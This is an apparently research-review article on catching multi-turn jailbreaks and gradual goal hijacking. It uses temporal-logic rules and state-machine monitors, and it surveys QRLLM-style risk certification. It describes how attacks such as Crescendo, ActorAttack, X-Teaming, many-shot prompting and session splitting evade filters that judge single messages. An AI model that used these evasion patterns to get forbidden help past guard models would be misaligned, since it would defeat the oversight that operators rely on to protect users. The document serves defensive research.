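# Monitoring whole conversations for multi-turn jailbreaks and gradual goal hijacking with temporal logic and state machines

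## Conversations as traces, and the logic used to check them

A multi-turn jailbreak is an attempt to get forbidden help from a chatbot through a sequence of messages, each of which may look harmless. Gradual goal hijacking is a related problem in agents, which are language-model programs that call tools and act for a user. Over several steps, someone moves the agent from its assigned goal to another one. As Li, Chen and colleagues observe in *SpecGuard* (2026), most guard models (the classifiers that screen a chatbot's traffic) judge single prompts, replies or turns, so they can miss an attack spread across several messages. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups adopted an older software engineering technique. They write the safety rule as a formula about the order of events, and a small program called a monitor rechecks the formula after every turn.

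Consider an example conversation with four turns, each consisting of a user message and the model's reply. In turn 1, the user asks how an ordinary door lock works, and the model gives a textbook explanation. In turn 2, he says that his neighbour is away and that he plans to look round her flat before she returns. He doesn't ask for anything, and the model suggests that he phone her first. In turn 3, he asks about the history of locks. In turn 4, he asks the model to rewrite its first answer as steps, and it does.

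A hobbyist could have sent the last message, and the reply would look ordinary in a lockpicking manual. The remark in turn 2 made no request. A safety policy would prohibit the combination of the remark and the reply, because it gives operational help to someone who has already said he wants to enter another person's home.

Agents produce the same kind of case. An agent that pays a refund before checking the refund policy makes the same two calls as a compliant agent, but in the wrong order. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes four such violations, which depend on order, history or count. A guard that checks one call at a time misses all four, because every call in them also occurs in some permitted run. The four cases show what a check without memory cannot express, but they don't show how often such violations occur in practice.

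### From messages to a trace

An atomic proposition is a yes-or-no fact about a turn. Four of them will do for the example:

- *goal*: the user states a harmful goal
- *asks*: the user asks for operational steps
- *steps*: the reply gives operational steps
- *withdraws*: the user takes the harmful goal back

A trace is the ordered record of the conversation, with one position per turn, and at each position stands the set of propositions that are true there. The conversation about the lock becomes

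∅ {goal} ∅ {asks, steps}

where ∅ is the empty set. Turns 1 and 3 are now identical, although one explained a mechanism and the other told some history. That loss is deliberate. Four propositions allow only sixteen different kinds of turn, and a machine can have a fixed response to each of the sixteen, which it could never have to every possible English message. The price is that a rule can only concern what the vocabulary covers: if nobody thought to include *goal*, no formula can recover it from the trace.

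### Operators that look forward and back

The formulas come from program verification. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) argued that the prevailing notions of program correctness reduce to invariance, where a property holds throughout a run, and eventuality, where one situation guarantees that another will follow. To reason about them, he adapted a tense logic, which philosophers had developed for statements about before and after. Some of the programs he considered, especially operating systems, are not supposed to halt, and standard linear temporal logic (LTL) describes infinite sequences.

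Conversations end, so their traces are finite. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) examines LTLf, the finite-trace version of linear temporal logic (LTL). Other researchers had already used LTLf in planning and business-process modelling. The table gives three forward-looking operators and three backward-looking ones from past-time LTL. The symbol ¬ means "not".

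| Formula | True at a turn when | Reading | Holds in the example at turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| X steps (next) | a next turn exists and *steps* is true there | The next reply gives operational steps | 3 |
| F steps (eventually) | *steps* is true at this turn or a later one | Sooner or later a reply gives operational steps | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| G ¬goal (always) | *goal* is false at this turn and every later one | From here on the user states no harmful goal | 3, 4 |
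| Y goal (previous) | a preceding turn exists and *goal* is true there | The user stated a harmful goal one turn ago | 3 |
| O goal (once) | *goal* is true at this turn or an earlier one | The user has at some point stated a harmful goal | 2, 3, 4 |
| ¬withdraws S goal (since) | *goal* was true at some turn up to now, and *withdraws* is false at every turn after it | The user stated a harmful goal and has not taken it back | 2, 3, 4 |

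"Once" and "since" agree here only because the user never withdraws anything. If he had written in turn 3 that the neighbour had given him a key, "once" would still hold in turn 4 but "since" would not. Choosing between them for a safety rule is a difficult policy decision because an attacker can also claim to have a key.

Some temporal logic formulas mean something different on finite traces than on infinite ones. Someone who wants a chatbot to keep returning to a safety notice might write GF notice, "always, eventually, a notice". On an infinite trace, this requires notices to keep recurring forever. On a finite trace, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, a formula of this shape is equivalent to a condition on the last position alone, so a single notice in the final reply satisfies it. Conditional rules such as G(request → F answer), "every request gets an answer in the same turn or a later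 one", keep a useful meaning on finite traces.

Backward-looking operators are convenient for a monitor because they refer only to events that have already happened. They mirror the forward-looking operators. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system of checked policies for tool-using agents, stores the history with the newest event first, so moving forward through the list means moving back in time. "Previous" then becomes "next", "once" becomes "eventually", and "since" becomes "until". Each of its three past operators also takes a window that limits how far back an event can be and still count. The same question of how long an earlier turn should matter arises with TemporalGuard, which checks past-time LTL policies over conversations.

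De Giacomo and colleagues (2020), in *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, report that formulas referring only to the past have the same expressive power as LTLf and allow an exponential improvement in computing the corresponding state machine. Translating between the two forms takes a lot of computation, however, so this improvement helps people who write their rules in the past form from the start.

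The rule for the lock conversation can take either form. The first defines a violation as F(goal ∧ F steps), where ∧ means "and": the user states a harmful goal, and operational steps appear in the same turn or later. The second defines it as F(steps ∧ O goal): operational steps appear in or after a turn where the user states a harmful goal. The two formulas match the same conversations.

### Why a violation is final

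The rule is G ¬(steps ∧ O goal), which means that the forbidden combination is absent at every turn. This is a safety property, so any conversation that breaks it has a finite opening stretch that already shows the breach, and nothing said afterwards can repair it. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, call this stretch a "bad prefix" and credit the idea to Kupferman and Vardi. In the example, the bad prefix is all four turns, and an apology from the user in turn 5 would not repair the breach because he has already been shown the steps.

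"Always not bad" is by definition the same as "not eventually bad", so a monitor for a safety rule can search for a bad turn and stop when it finds one.

Other rules cannot be violated while a conversation is still open. Suppose a service must eventually give a helpline number to any user who mentions self-harm. After ten turns without a number, the eleventh may still supply it. To handle such rules, Bauer and colleagues give a monitor three possible verdicts. A formula is false if no continuation of the run could satisfy it, true if every continuation would, and inconclusive otherwise. Their example is a rule that nothing bad may happen before a program has called its initialisation function. Once the program has made that call without anything bad happening first, the rule is true whatever happens later.

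A rule of the form "always not bad" normally can't be confirmed as satisfied while the user can still type, because a later message could break it. Until the monitor raises an alarm, its verdict is inconclusive, and the lack of an alarm shows only that the conversation has not broken the rule yet.

Runtime verification checks a run as it happens or from its log. Model checking, an older technique, examines every execution a system could produce and needs a precise model of the system. Runtime verification checks only whether the observed execution obeys the rule, so it can be used on black boxes, as Bauer and colleagues note. This is a large advantage for language models. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, treats static verification of a whole pipeline containing a language model as currently impractical. It presents runtime verification as a complement to static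 verification, with TemporalGuard as one example.

### A machine with two states

*Automata-less Monitoring via Trace-Checking*, by Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, defines monitoring as deciding from the finite trace so far whether all possible continuations satisfy a specification or all violate it. The usual tool is a deterministic finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states, a starting state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that takes the current state and the current turn's propositions and returns the next state.

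For F(bad), where *bad* is any combination of propositions at a single turn, two states suffice. Call them *search* and *alarm*.

- From *search*, move to *alarm* if the current turn satisfies *bad*; otherwise stay in *search*.
- From *alarm*, stay in *alarm* whatever comes.

The machine accepts in *alarm* and can never leave that state, just as no continuation of the conversation can undo a bad prefix. SpecGuard uses the same automaton for rules about a single turn and a three-state version for rules that link two neighbouring turns.

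It can be run over the lock conversation with two definitions of *bad*. The simpler one is goal ∧ steps, which holds when a harmful goal and operational steps appear in the same turn. The other is steps ∧ O goal, which requires the trace to include the truth value of O goal as another proposition.

| Turn | Propositions | State after the turn, bad = goal ∧ steps | State after the turn, bad = steps ∧ O goal |
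|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∅ | search | search |
| 2 | {goal, O goal} | search | search |
| 3 | {O goal} | search | search |
| 4 | {asks, steps, O goal} | search | alarm |

The automaton never leaves *search* when its condition is goal ∧ steps. Although it has a state and reads the turns in order, it does no better than a filter that checks each turn alone, because the condition doesn't refer to anything earlier. The difference with O goal is that it turns true in turn 2 and stays true, so a second machine with two states has to store it and pass it to the first. Combined, the two machines have three states that a conversation can reach: no goal so far, goal stated, and alarm. The monitor only has to store the current state, not the text of the conversation.

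Finite memory limits what an automaton can check. It can enforce "at most two transfers" by using a state for each transfer, but *SoK* classes a limit on the rate of false alarms over a rolling window as outside plain past-time LTL, which has no arithmetic, and recommends either a finite encoding or a richer language. A single trace also assumes a single order of events. Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, objects to that assumption when several agents run at once, because the agent making a decision may not know about an event that appears earlier in the log. This problem does not arise when one user talks to one chatbot.

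### Labelling and checking

Every monitor of this kind labels the conversation, turning text into propositions, and then checks the propositions using a formula or an automaton. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) defines the labelling function as a map from the whole history of inputs and outputs to the set of propositions that are now true. The function may need the whole history because one message can be a partial observation. For example, "go back to your first answer" means little without that answer.

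The mathematical guarantees cover only the checking step. Alamdari and colleagues prove that when their monitor reports a violation, no continuation could satisfy the rule. Their theorem assumes a perfect labelling function, which assigns no wrong propositions and omits no relevant ones. Li and colleagues prove that each of their automata accepts exactly the traces that satisfy its formula. This guarantee also applies only to the trace as given, and it doesn't assume that the labels are right.

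How much that leaves exposed depends on the propositions. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also evaluates propositions outside its checker and passes it only the truth values. But its propositions are facts that ordinary code can check exactly, such as which tool an agent called or whether a string occurs in a result. Deciding whether a man who means to "look round" a flat has stated a harmful goal requires interpretation.

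If the labeller misses *goal* in turn 2, the trace becomes ∅ ∅ ∅ {asks, steps} and the automaton stays in *search*, which is correct for that trace. If the labeller instead marks *goal* when the user was describing a character in his novel, O goal is true for the rest of the conversation, and any later reply containing steps sets off the alarm. Because the automaton keeps a memory of earlier turns, a labelling error can affect later checks, which doesn't happen with a filter that starts afresh with each message.

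Li and colleagues rule out propositions such as "this reply completes a jailbreak", which leave the whole judgement to the labeller. The formula would then only repeat the verdict of an upstream classifier, and nobody could inspect the reasons for it.

The formula can be wrong as well. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes specification as the bottleneck of the field. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language-model translations from English into a formal planning language were correct in meaning. These figures apply only loosely here, because that language is not LTL and the survey leaves out plain chatbots, but the rule used above is also wrongly specified. It forbids operational steps once the user has stated a harmful goal, even if the steps have nothing to do with that goal. If the user gives up on the flat and asks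 for a soup recipe, the automaton still goes to *alarm*, as the formula specifies. Replacing *steps* with "steps that would help with the stated goal" fixes the rule but makes the labeller's question harder to answer.

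## Multi-turn attacks and why filters that read one message miss them

What a labeller should look for depends on how attackers spread a request over a conversation. *SoK: Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks* (2026) reviews 45 published methods and describes them all with one model. (SoK is short for "systematization of knowledge", a common label in security research. The fact-checking survey mentioned earlier is a different paper.)

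The model has three parties. The attacker has a target, written T, which is the forbidden thing he wants. The victim is the language model that answers him. The judge belongs to the experiment and scores what the attacker has obtained so far against T. On each turn the attacker revises his plan in light of the conversation, sends a message and receives a reply, and both go into the history. The judge then gives a score, s_t. The attack succeeds if

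s_t ≥ τ for some turn t ≤ N

where τ is the judge's threshold and N is the largest number of turns allowed. In the lock conversation, T is a set of steps for opening the neighbour's door, and the attack succeeds in turn 4.

The experimenter gives the judge the target T, but a monitor has only the transcript, and most transcripts have no hidden target. To prevent harm, the monitor also has to stop the reply in the first turn where the judge's score would reach τ. If it raises the alarm one turn later, it classifies the conversation correctly, but the user already has the steps.

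### What the attacks look like in a transcript

In Crescendo, the user opens with an informational, historical or fictional question and narrows the subject from one message to the next, building on what the model has just written. Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues (2026) examined successful Crescendo conversations in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* and found that the attackers rarely state the final harmful request directly. The unsafe text appears in the model's reply. In the terms of the lock example, *steps* becomes true but *goal* may stay false to the end, in which case the rule G ¬(steps ∧ O goal) would miss the conversation. A rule for Crescendo needs a proposition that describes where the questions are heading.

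In ActorAttack, the user asks about a person, an organisation or an object connected with the forbidden topic and reaches the topic through that connection. *THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to actor-network theory, a school of sociology that studies how people and things are linked. The questions look like an interest in biography or history until they turn from who did something to how it was done.

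Other attackers split a harmful goal into parts that are each innocent. Every turn may then be harmless, because the harmful product exists only once someone combines the answers. If all the parts occur in one conversation, a monitor can at least track which ones the user has collected. If the attacker opens a separate conversation for each part and combines the answers himself, no single trace contains the violation, so no formula over a single trace can detect it.

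X-Teaming uses several language models to plan, carry out, check and rewrite an attack. The transcript may show the user returning to the same aim with a different framing after a refusal, but it doesn't show how many models wrote the user's messages. Searching for fixed phrases is a poor way to detect these attacks because each message depends on the previous reply.

An attack can also use a word such as "it" to refer back to an earlier message, as in CoSafe, a test set from 2024. A filter that reads only the later message can't determine what "it" refers to. *Defensive M2S* (2026) cites success rates of 14% to 56% across models for these attacks, though the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

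Many-shot jailbreaking is a borderline case of a multi-turn attack because the whole attack can arrive in one message. The attacker writes a long fake dialogue in which an assistant complies with one forbidden request after another, and the real model tends to continue the pattern. Li and colleagues list it as a multi-turn attack with Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming, whereas the jailbreak *SoK* excludes single prompts that contain invented dialogues.

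The exclusion makes sense for a monitor that works turn by turn. The imitated conversation takes up one position in the trace, however many exchanges it contains, so a rule about the order of turns can't detect it. A filter that reads single messages receives the whole attack in its input. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) describes one such filter, which counts the question-and-answer pairs inside a message and flags any message with more than three.

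The jailbreak *SoK* sorts attacks by what the attacker sets up, then examines how much a defender has to read to recognize the intent.

| Type | What the attacker arranges | Example | What the defender has to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue escalation | The messages and the context they build up | Crescendo, ActorAttack | The whole conversation |
| Strategy refinement | The plan, often revised after replies | X-Teaming | Usually the whole conversation |
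| Trajectory branching | Several related attempts at one target, where the results of one guide the others | Tempest | All the branches together |
| Session splitting | The target itself, divided among separate conversations | Context-Fractured Decomposition | Several conversations, linked to each other |

The types overlap. Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming each belong to both of the first two types, and the two reviewers who assigned the labels initially disagreed on five of the 45 methods. For someone building a monitor, the last column matters more than the type names. A monitor needs only a trace of one conversation for the first two types. For the other two, the operator first has to work out which conversations belong together, and temporal logic doesn't help with that.

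### When no message reaches the threshold

Suppose a filter gives every user message a score between 0 and 1 and blocks at 0.7. A simple way to extend it to conversations is to take the highest score so far. The table applies this, with invented scores, to the lock conversation and to a hobbyist's conversation that ends with the same message.

| | Man with the absent neighbour | Hobbyist |
|---|---|---|
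| Turn 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Turn 2 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Turn 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Turn 4 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Highest score | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Average | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Sum | 1.15 | 0.75 |

The highest score is 0.55 in both columns, so both conversations pass. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 blocks both. No threshold can separate them, because the filter scores the last message by itself and that message is the same in both conversations.

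Averaging scores across turns doesn't help either. Corll proves that a weighted average can never exceed the largest score in it. Twenty turns that each score 0.5 have the same average as one such turn, so a user who keeps trying looks no more suspicious than one who tried once.

Adding the scores separates the two columns at a threshold of 1.0, but a harmless chat of twelve turns at 0.10 each would total 1.20, more than the attack. Detectors that add up scores therefore need to correct for length. *SafeDream* (2026), for example, rescales each turn's score and subtracts the level typical of harmless conversations before adding it to the total.

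Even a well-tuned sum loses information that a trace keeps. A crime novelist could produce the same four scores as the man with the absent neighbour, and a rule that receives only the scores has to treat the two alike. Their traces differ, provided that the labeller assigns *goal* correctly in turn 2.

Accumulating scores across turns also works only if some turns score above zero. Corll's formula gives higher scores when suspicious turns persist, but it takes its per-turn scores from a list of suspicious phrases. It caught none of the conversations in a Crescendo-style dataset, because attackers who avoid those phrases score zero in every turn.

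### The highest-score rule on real conversations

Sheta and colleagues tested the highest-score rule. They scored messages with GradSafe, which computes the direction in which the protected model's parameters would have to move to make compliance with a message more likely, then compares it with the direction that known unsafe prompts produce. The test set contained 537 jailbreak conversations written by people and 2,000 conversations, matched for number of turns, from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs.

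On Llama 3.1 8B, the rule reached an AUC of 0.81, meaning that a randomly chosen attack had an 81% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen ordinary conversation. Random guessing would give 50%. With the threshold set to flag 10% of the ordinary conversations, the rule caught 51% of the attacks, apparently because human attackers often write at least one message that gives them away.

On 149 successful Crescendo conversations, the AUC fell to 0.50. When Sheta and colleagues joined up to three neighbouring messages before scoring them, the AUC dropped to 0.31, so ordinary users usually scored as more dangerous than the attackers. They attribute this partly to the neutral, formal tone of Crescendo messages, whereas real chats contain emotional or policy-sensitive material and sometimes jailbreak templates. Meta's guard model, Llama Guard 3, caught none of the successful Crescendo attacks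 at the same 10% false-positive rate.

Both detectors saw only the user's messages because the experiment tested what a defender can know before the model answers. This makes Crescendo especially hard to detect, since the unsafe text is in the replies. A filter that also checks finished replies should do better against Crescendo. It would do less well on the lock conversation, where the reply looks harmless by itself.

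Giving a detector more text doesn't reliably improve detection. When Sheta and colleagues joined all the user's messages and scored them together, the AUC for human-written attacks fell from 0.81 to 0.74 on Llama. They think the harmless turns dilute the signal. On Qwen2.5-7B, however, joining the messages raised the AUC from 0.56 to 0.59, so dilution can't be the whole explanation.

In the same experiment, Sheta and colleagues first tuned a threshold for three-message windows on 183 harmless conversations written by a language model. The threshold flagged 9% of those conversations but 91% of the ones in WildChat. A low false-positive rate on synthetic conversations is therefore weak evidence that a monitor is usable, whether it uses scores or formulas.

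Several guard models now take the conversation as input, and some handle context well. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.695 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.997 for Qwen3Guard on a set of human-written conversations. Qwen3Guard achieved its near-perfect score without any temporal formula. The failures above are therefore a much stronger argument against judging messages in isolation than against learned classifiers.

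Li and colleagues have a different objection to guards that receive the full history, which is that the guards' verdicts don't refer to the temporal structure between turns. The operator gets a label or a score but isn't told which earlier turn mattered or which condition it met. If these guards are already accurate, the case for a formal monitor has to rest on being able to inspect and change its rule.

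### The turn in which an attack first shows

If single messages were enough to identify attacks, a good detector would stop most attacks at the first message. THRD is a detector that combines a score for the current turn with evidence from earlier ones. Ma and colleagues ran X-Teaming conversations of up to seven turns against two small open models and recorded the turn in which THRD first refused.

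| Model under attack | First refusal in turn 1 | In turn 2 | In turn 3 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.0% | 55.8% | 26.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.1% | 61.8% | 9.1% |

THRD first refused in turn 2 or later in 82% of cases on Qwen and 71% on Llama. Ma and colleagues conclude that over 70% of multi-turn attacks cannot be detected before the second turn.

That conclusion goes slightly beyond the data. The table records when one detector refused, and a stricter threshold would have moved some refusals to turn 1 but also refused more harmless requests. A refusal in turn 2 also doesn't prove that the refusal depended on turn 1, since the second message may have been suspicious on its own.

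Removing the history from the detector is a better test. X-Teaming attacks on Llama, using harmful requests from the HarmBench test set, succeeded 86.7% of the time with no defence and 1.6% with the full detector. Ma and colleagues then removed the two components that examine the conversation history and the model's replies, leaving only the one that judges the current turn. That component alone achieved more than half of the full detector's reduction in successful attacks, but 33.3% of attacks still succeeded.

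They also applied two single-prompt defences, PROACT and SAGE, separately to each turn. Between 17.5% and 86.2% of X-Teaming attacks still succeeded, depending on the model and the set of requests. The lowest rate came from SAGE on Llama, where SAGE also refused 99.6% of the harmless questions in a test of excessive caution. Against the same two defences, only 2.4% to 6.7% of attacks succeeded with Tempest, which searches through branching conversations. Filters without memory therefore stop some multi-turn attacks quite well, and a benchmark built on Tempest alone would make memory look unnecessary.

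Nearly all of THRD's refusals came within the first three turns. A monitor with a short memory could have handled most of this set, but Ma and colleagues expect attacks that spread their aim over longer conversations to be harder. Their results can't show how much memory a monitor would need for those attacks.

### How robust the models of 2026 are

The models in these experiments are small, and several date from 2024. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares the success rates of single prompts and multi-turn attacks on large commercial models. The rate rose from 2.19% with single prompts to 11.16% with multi-turn attacks for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4. Within each attack strategy, success rates differed between models by as much as 80 to 89 percentage points. Cisco sells security products and has an interest in such findings, but one would expect multi-turn attacks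 to succeed more often than single prompts.

The cause of the gap is less clear, because a multi-turn attacker also gets more attempts. If every attempt on GPT-5.4 had an independent 2.74% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 24% of the time, close to the multi-turn figure. Real attempts aren't independent, and Cisco's attackers may not have made ten, but the calculation shows that repetition alone could produce a gap of this size.

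Researchers disagree about how much of multi-turn jailbreaks' success comes from repetition. Corll relies on a 2025 paper by Yang and colleagues, *Multi-turn jailbreaks are simpler than they seem*, which found multi-turn jailbreaks roughly equivalent to retrying single-turn ones. The jailbreak *SoK* reports contrary evidence from an experiment on four 2024 models. Asking directly succeeded in 5% to 43% of cases, repeating the request with minor rewording in 9% to 45%, and a gradual approach over a conversation of similar length in 44% to 96%.

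The answer affects what a monitor should check. Repetition is easy to express as a temporal rule, such as "the user has returned to a refused request three times", and the labeller only has to recognise the same request again. A gradual attack may contain no refusals to count. The experiment in *SoK* supports preparing for gradual attacks, though it tested only one such method, on models that are now two generations old.

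The developers' own reports give few figures comparable to Cisco's. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship since September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cover cyber jailbreaks in general. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says the new model is also more robust across longer trajectories, citing offline tests and internal and external jailbreak testing.

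In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes the model's multi-turn behaviour as in line with that of Opus 4.8, with fewer failed and borderline responses in a new multi-turn test on election integrity. In the Claude Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic reports that it updated part of its multi-turn tests to keep up with changing attacks, and that the model's overall safety performance is comparable to that of Sonnet 4.6.

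Such changes make trends hard to interpret. *Section 8*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports 94% appropriate responses in multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 64% for Opus 4.6, and links the improvement to updated graders. Some of the 30-point gain may therefore come from the change in grading. The test also measures how well a model responds to a person at risk, not how often an attacker succeeds.

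In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI also reports improving its safeguards' ability to handle context across conversations. Session splitting makes this necessary because a monitor limited to one conversation receives only one of the parts.

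## How QRLLM estimates the chance that a conversation turns harmful

A success rate on a fixed set of attacks depends on which attacks the tester chose. In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) imagine a benchmark of 20 attacks with five messages each. It can reveal at most 20 harmful conversations, but its 100 messages can be recombined into up to 100⁵ (ten billion) conversations of the same length, too many to run. Their framework draws conversations at random from such a set and calculates a range for the probability that a conversation drawn this way turns harmful. They called it QRLLM in October 2025 and renamed it C3LLM in a February 2026 revision.

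QRLLM measures how a model behaves in tests rather than monitoring users' conversations, but it still requires a formal definition of a harmful conversation.

### A graph of questions

Each test scenario has a harmful target from HarmBench, written q*. Wang and colleagues add 100 less harmful queries about people and books connected with the target. Language models write these queries in the style of ActorAttack. Each query is a node in a graph, and an edge joins two queries if they are similar in meaning but not nearly identical, so a path through the graph resembles a conversation that stays on one subject.

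A Markov process then generates the conversations. In such a process, the probability of the next step depends only on the current state. Wang and colleagues don't want to ask the same query twice, so the state has to contain the queries already used as well as the current one:

state = (v, S), where v is the current query and S is the set of queries used so far

This is the same technique as storing O goal in a monitor's state. If no unused query is available, the process moves to a terminal state and stops.

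### Three ways to draw a conversation

Take four queries about locks, and suppose that edges join them in a line, A–B–C–D:

- A: who invented the modern door lock?
- B: how does an ordinary door lock work?
- C: how do locksmiths train?
- D: how does a locksmith let in an owner who has lost his key?

D is closest to the harmful target and A is furthest from it. A conversation consists of three different queries.

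The random-node distribution ignores the edges. It picks any of the four queries first, then any of the remaining three, then either of the last two. Each of the 24 possible conversations has probability 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/24.

The graph-path distribution follows the edges backwards from the last query. If the last query is D, the one before it must be C and the first must be B, so B, C, D has a raw probability of 1/4. If the last query is C, the one before it is B or D with equal probability. If it is B, the first must be A, so A, B, C has a raw probability of 1/8. If it is D, no query can come before it because C is already used. The other two conversations follow by symmetry. The four raw probabilities add up to 3/4, so dividing each by 3/4 makes the total 1.

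A second version of the graph path restricts the last query to those close to the target. In the example, that leaves only D.

| Conversation | Random node | Graph path, any last query | Graph path, last query near the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1/24 | 1/6 | 0 |
| B, C, D | 1/24 | 1/3 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 1/24 | 1/3 | 0 |
| D, C, B | 1/24 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Each of the other 20 | 1/24 | 0 | 0 |

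The third distribution, adaptive with rejection, also follows the edges, but its next step depends on whether the model answers or refuses the current query. If the model answers B, the process gives C a larger weight h and A a smaller weight l, so it moves towards the target with probability h/(h + l). If the model refuses B, the weights swap and the process tends to step back to A.

*How catastrophic is your LLM?*, an article for general readers by the paper's Amazon co-authors, presents independent sampling, connected paths and adaptive sampling as rising levels of attacker capability. Even the adaptive attacker is fairly limited because, unlike a Crescendo attacker, it can only choose among prewritten queries. The framework would allow a second language model to rewrite the queries as the conversation develops, but the experiments didn't include one.

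The adaptive distribution also makes models harder to compare. Two models that refuse different queries then receive different follow-up queries, which may account for part of any gap between their results.

### The event and its interval

Let r_i be the model's reply in turn i. A judge, here OpenAI's GPT-4o, receives the reply and returns J(r_i) = 1 if it reveals the target q*, and 0 otherwise. For conversations of n turns drawn from a distribution D_n, Wang and colleagues want to bound

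p = Pr[J(r_i) = 1 for at least one turn i]

In temporal logic, the event is the simple rule F(bad), which means that the judge returns 1 for at least one reply. The judge's definition refers to one reply at a time, so the history affects the result only by changing what the model replies. If an attacker collects a harmful answer in pieces, the conversation counts as harmful only if the judge classifies at least one piece as revealing the target.

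To estimate p, Wang and colleagues draw 50 conversations for each combination of scenario and distribution, and count the ones in which the event occurs. If the draws are independent, the number of failures X follows a binomial distribution:

Pr(X = j) = C(50, j) pʲ (1 − p)⁵⁰⁻ʲ

where C(50, j) is the number of ways to choose j conversations out of 50.

Suppose that 30 of the 50 conversations fail. The obvious estimate is 60%, but a somewhat higher or lower p could easily produce the same count. The Clopper–Pearson method, which dates from 1934, discards the values of p that would make the count too surprising. For a 95% interval, it allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. The lower end p_L and the upper end p_U are the solutions of

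Pr(X ≥ 30) = 0.025 when p = p_L

Pr(X ≤ 30) = 0.025 when p = p_U

Solving these equations numerically gives p_L = 45.2% and p_U = 73.6%. Over many repetitions of the procedure, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true p.

If none of the 50 conversations turns harmful, the lower end of the interval is zero. The chance of 50 harmless conversations in a row is (1 − p)⁵⁰, and setting this equal to 0.025 gives an upper end of p = 7.1%. Fifty conversations without a failure are therefore compatible with a true rate of about one harmful conversation in fourteen. To bring the upper end below 1%, a tester would need 368 conversations without a failure.

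These formulas don't depend on the number of possible conversations. Fifty independent draws give the same interval whether the space contains 24 conversations or ten billion, so the method works even when the space is very large.

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) calculates a safety bound for a whole conversation from bounds for single turns. If a model is safe with a probability of at least 99% in each turn, whatever came before, multiplying these probabilities gives a lower bound of about 95% for five turns and 82% for twenty. The paper groups similar conversation states to get a less pessimistic bound. Wang and colleagues avoid the multiplication by sampling whole conversations, but they need new samples for each conversation length they want to certify.

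### Results for models from 2024 and 2025

The October 2025 version covers 68 scenarios, 40 on cybercrime and 28 on chemical and biological harm. It tests five models, dating from July 2024 (Mistral Large) to August 2025 (gpt-oss-120b). All conversations in the main experiment have five turns. The table shows the median lower and upper bounds over the 40 cybercrime scenarios.

| Model | Random node, with jailbreak text | Graph path, any last query | Graph path, last query near the target | Adaptive with rejection |
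|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 12.3–37.1% | 19.5–46.7% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 22.9–50.8% | 30.9–59.7% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3% | 26.4–54.8% | 43.2–71.8% | 39.3–68.2% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2% | 40.3–69.1% | 53.3–80.5% | 56.5–83.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 47.2–75.3% | 54.3–81.3% | 54.3–81.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4 did better on chemical and biological harm, where its median interval under all four distributions was 0.1–10.6%, which corresponds to one failure in 50. Mistral Large and DeepSeek-R1 both reached 55.4–82.1% in this category in the random-node runs.

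Only the random-node runs included known jailbreak text, which Wang and colleagues placed before some of the queries. The text had little effect on the two safest models and apparently a large effect on the two weakest. The main experiment has no random-node runs without this text, so comparing the random-node column with the others can't show how much a coherent order of questions adds to the risk.

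The two graph-path columns allow a cleaner comparison. In the cybercrime scenarios, ending near the target raised both bounds for every model. On chemical and biological harm, Claude's interval didn't change and gpt-oss-120b's fell from 7.2–29.1% to 4.5–24.3%, so the effect wasn't consistent there, although Wang and colleagues describe it as consistent.

QRLLM also compares its lower bounds with the failure rates from two fixed tests. One test sends each of the 100 queries separately, and the other arranges them into 20 fixed conversations of five queries each. The lower bound exceeded the single-query failure rate by more than five percentage points in 982 of the 1,360 combinations of model, scenario and distribution, but it exceeded the fixed-conversation rate by that margin in only 170.

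The first comparison is weaker than it looks, because a five-turn conversation gives the model five chances to fail, while a single query gives it only one. The second comparison is fairer, and the certificate showed a clearly higher risk than the fixed test in one of eight cases. The fixed test may still have understated the risk in some of the others, because a lower bound is conservative by design.

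Repetition alone doesn't seem to explain some individual cases. Wang and colleagues found that models sometimes refused a query on its own but answered it when it was asked among other questions, even unrelated ones. In other cases, earlier turns clarified a vague question, and the model gave a harmful answer instead of a general one. They give examples of both patterns but don't count how often each occurred.

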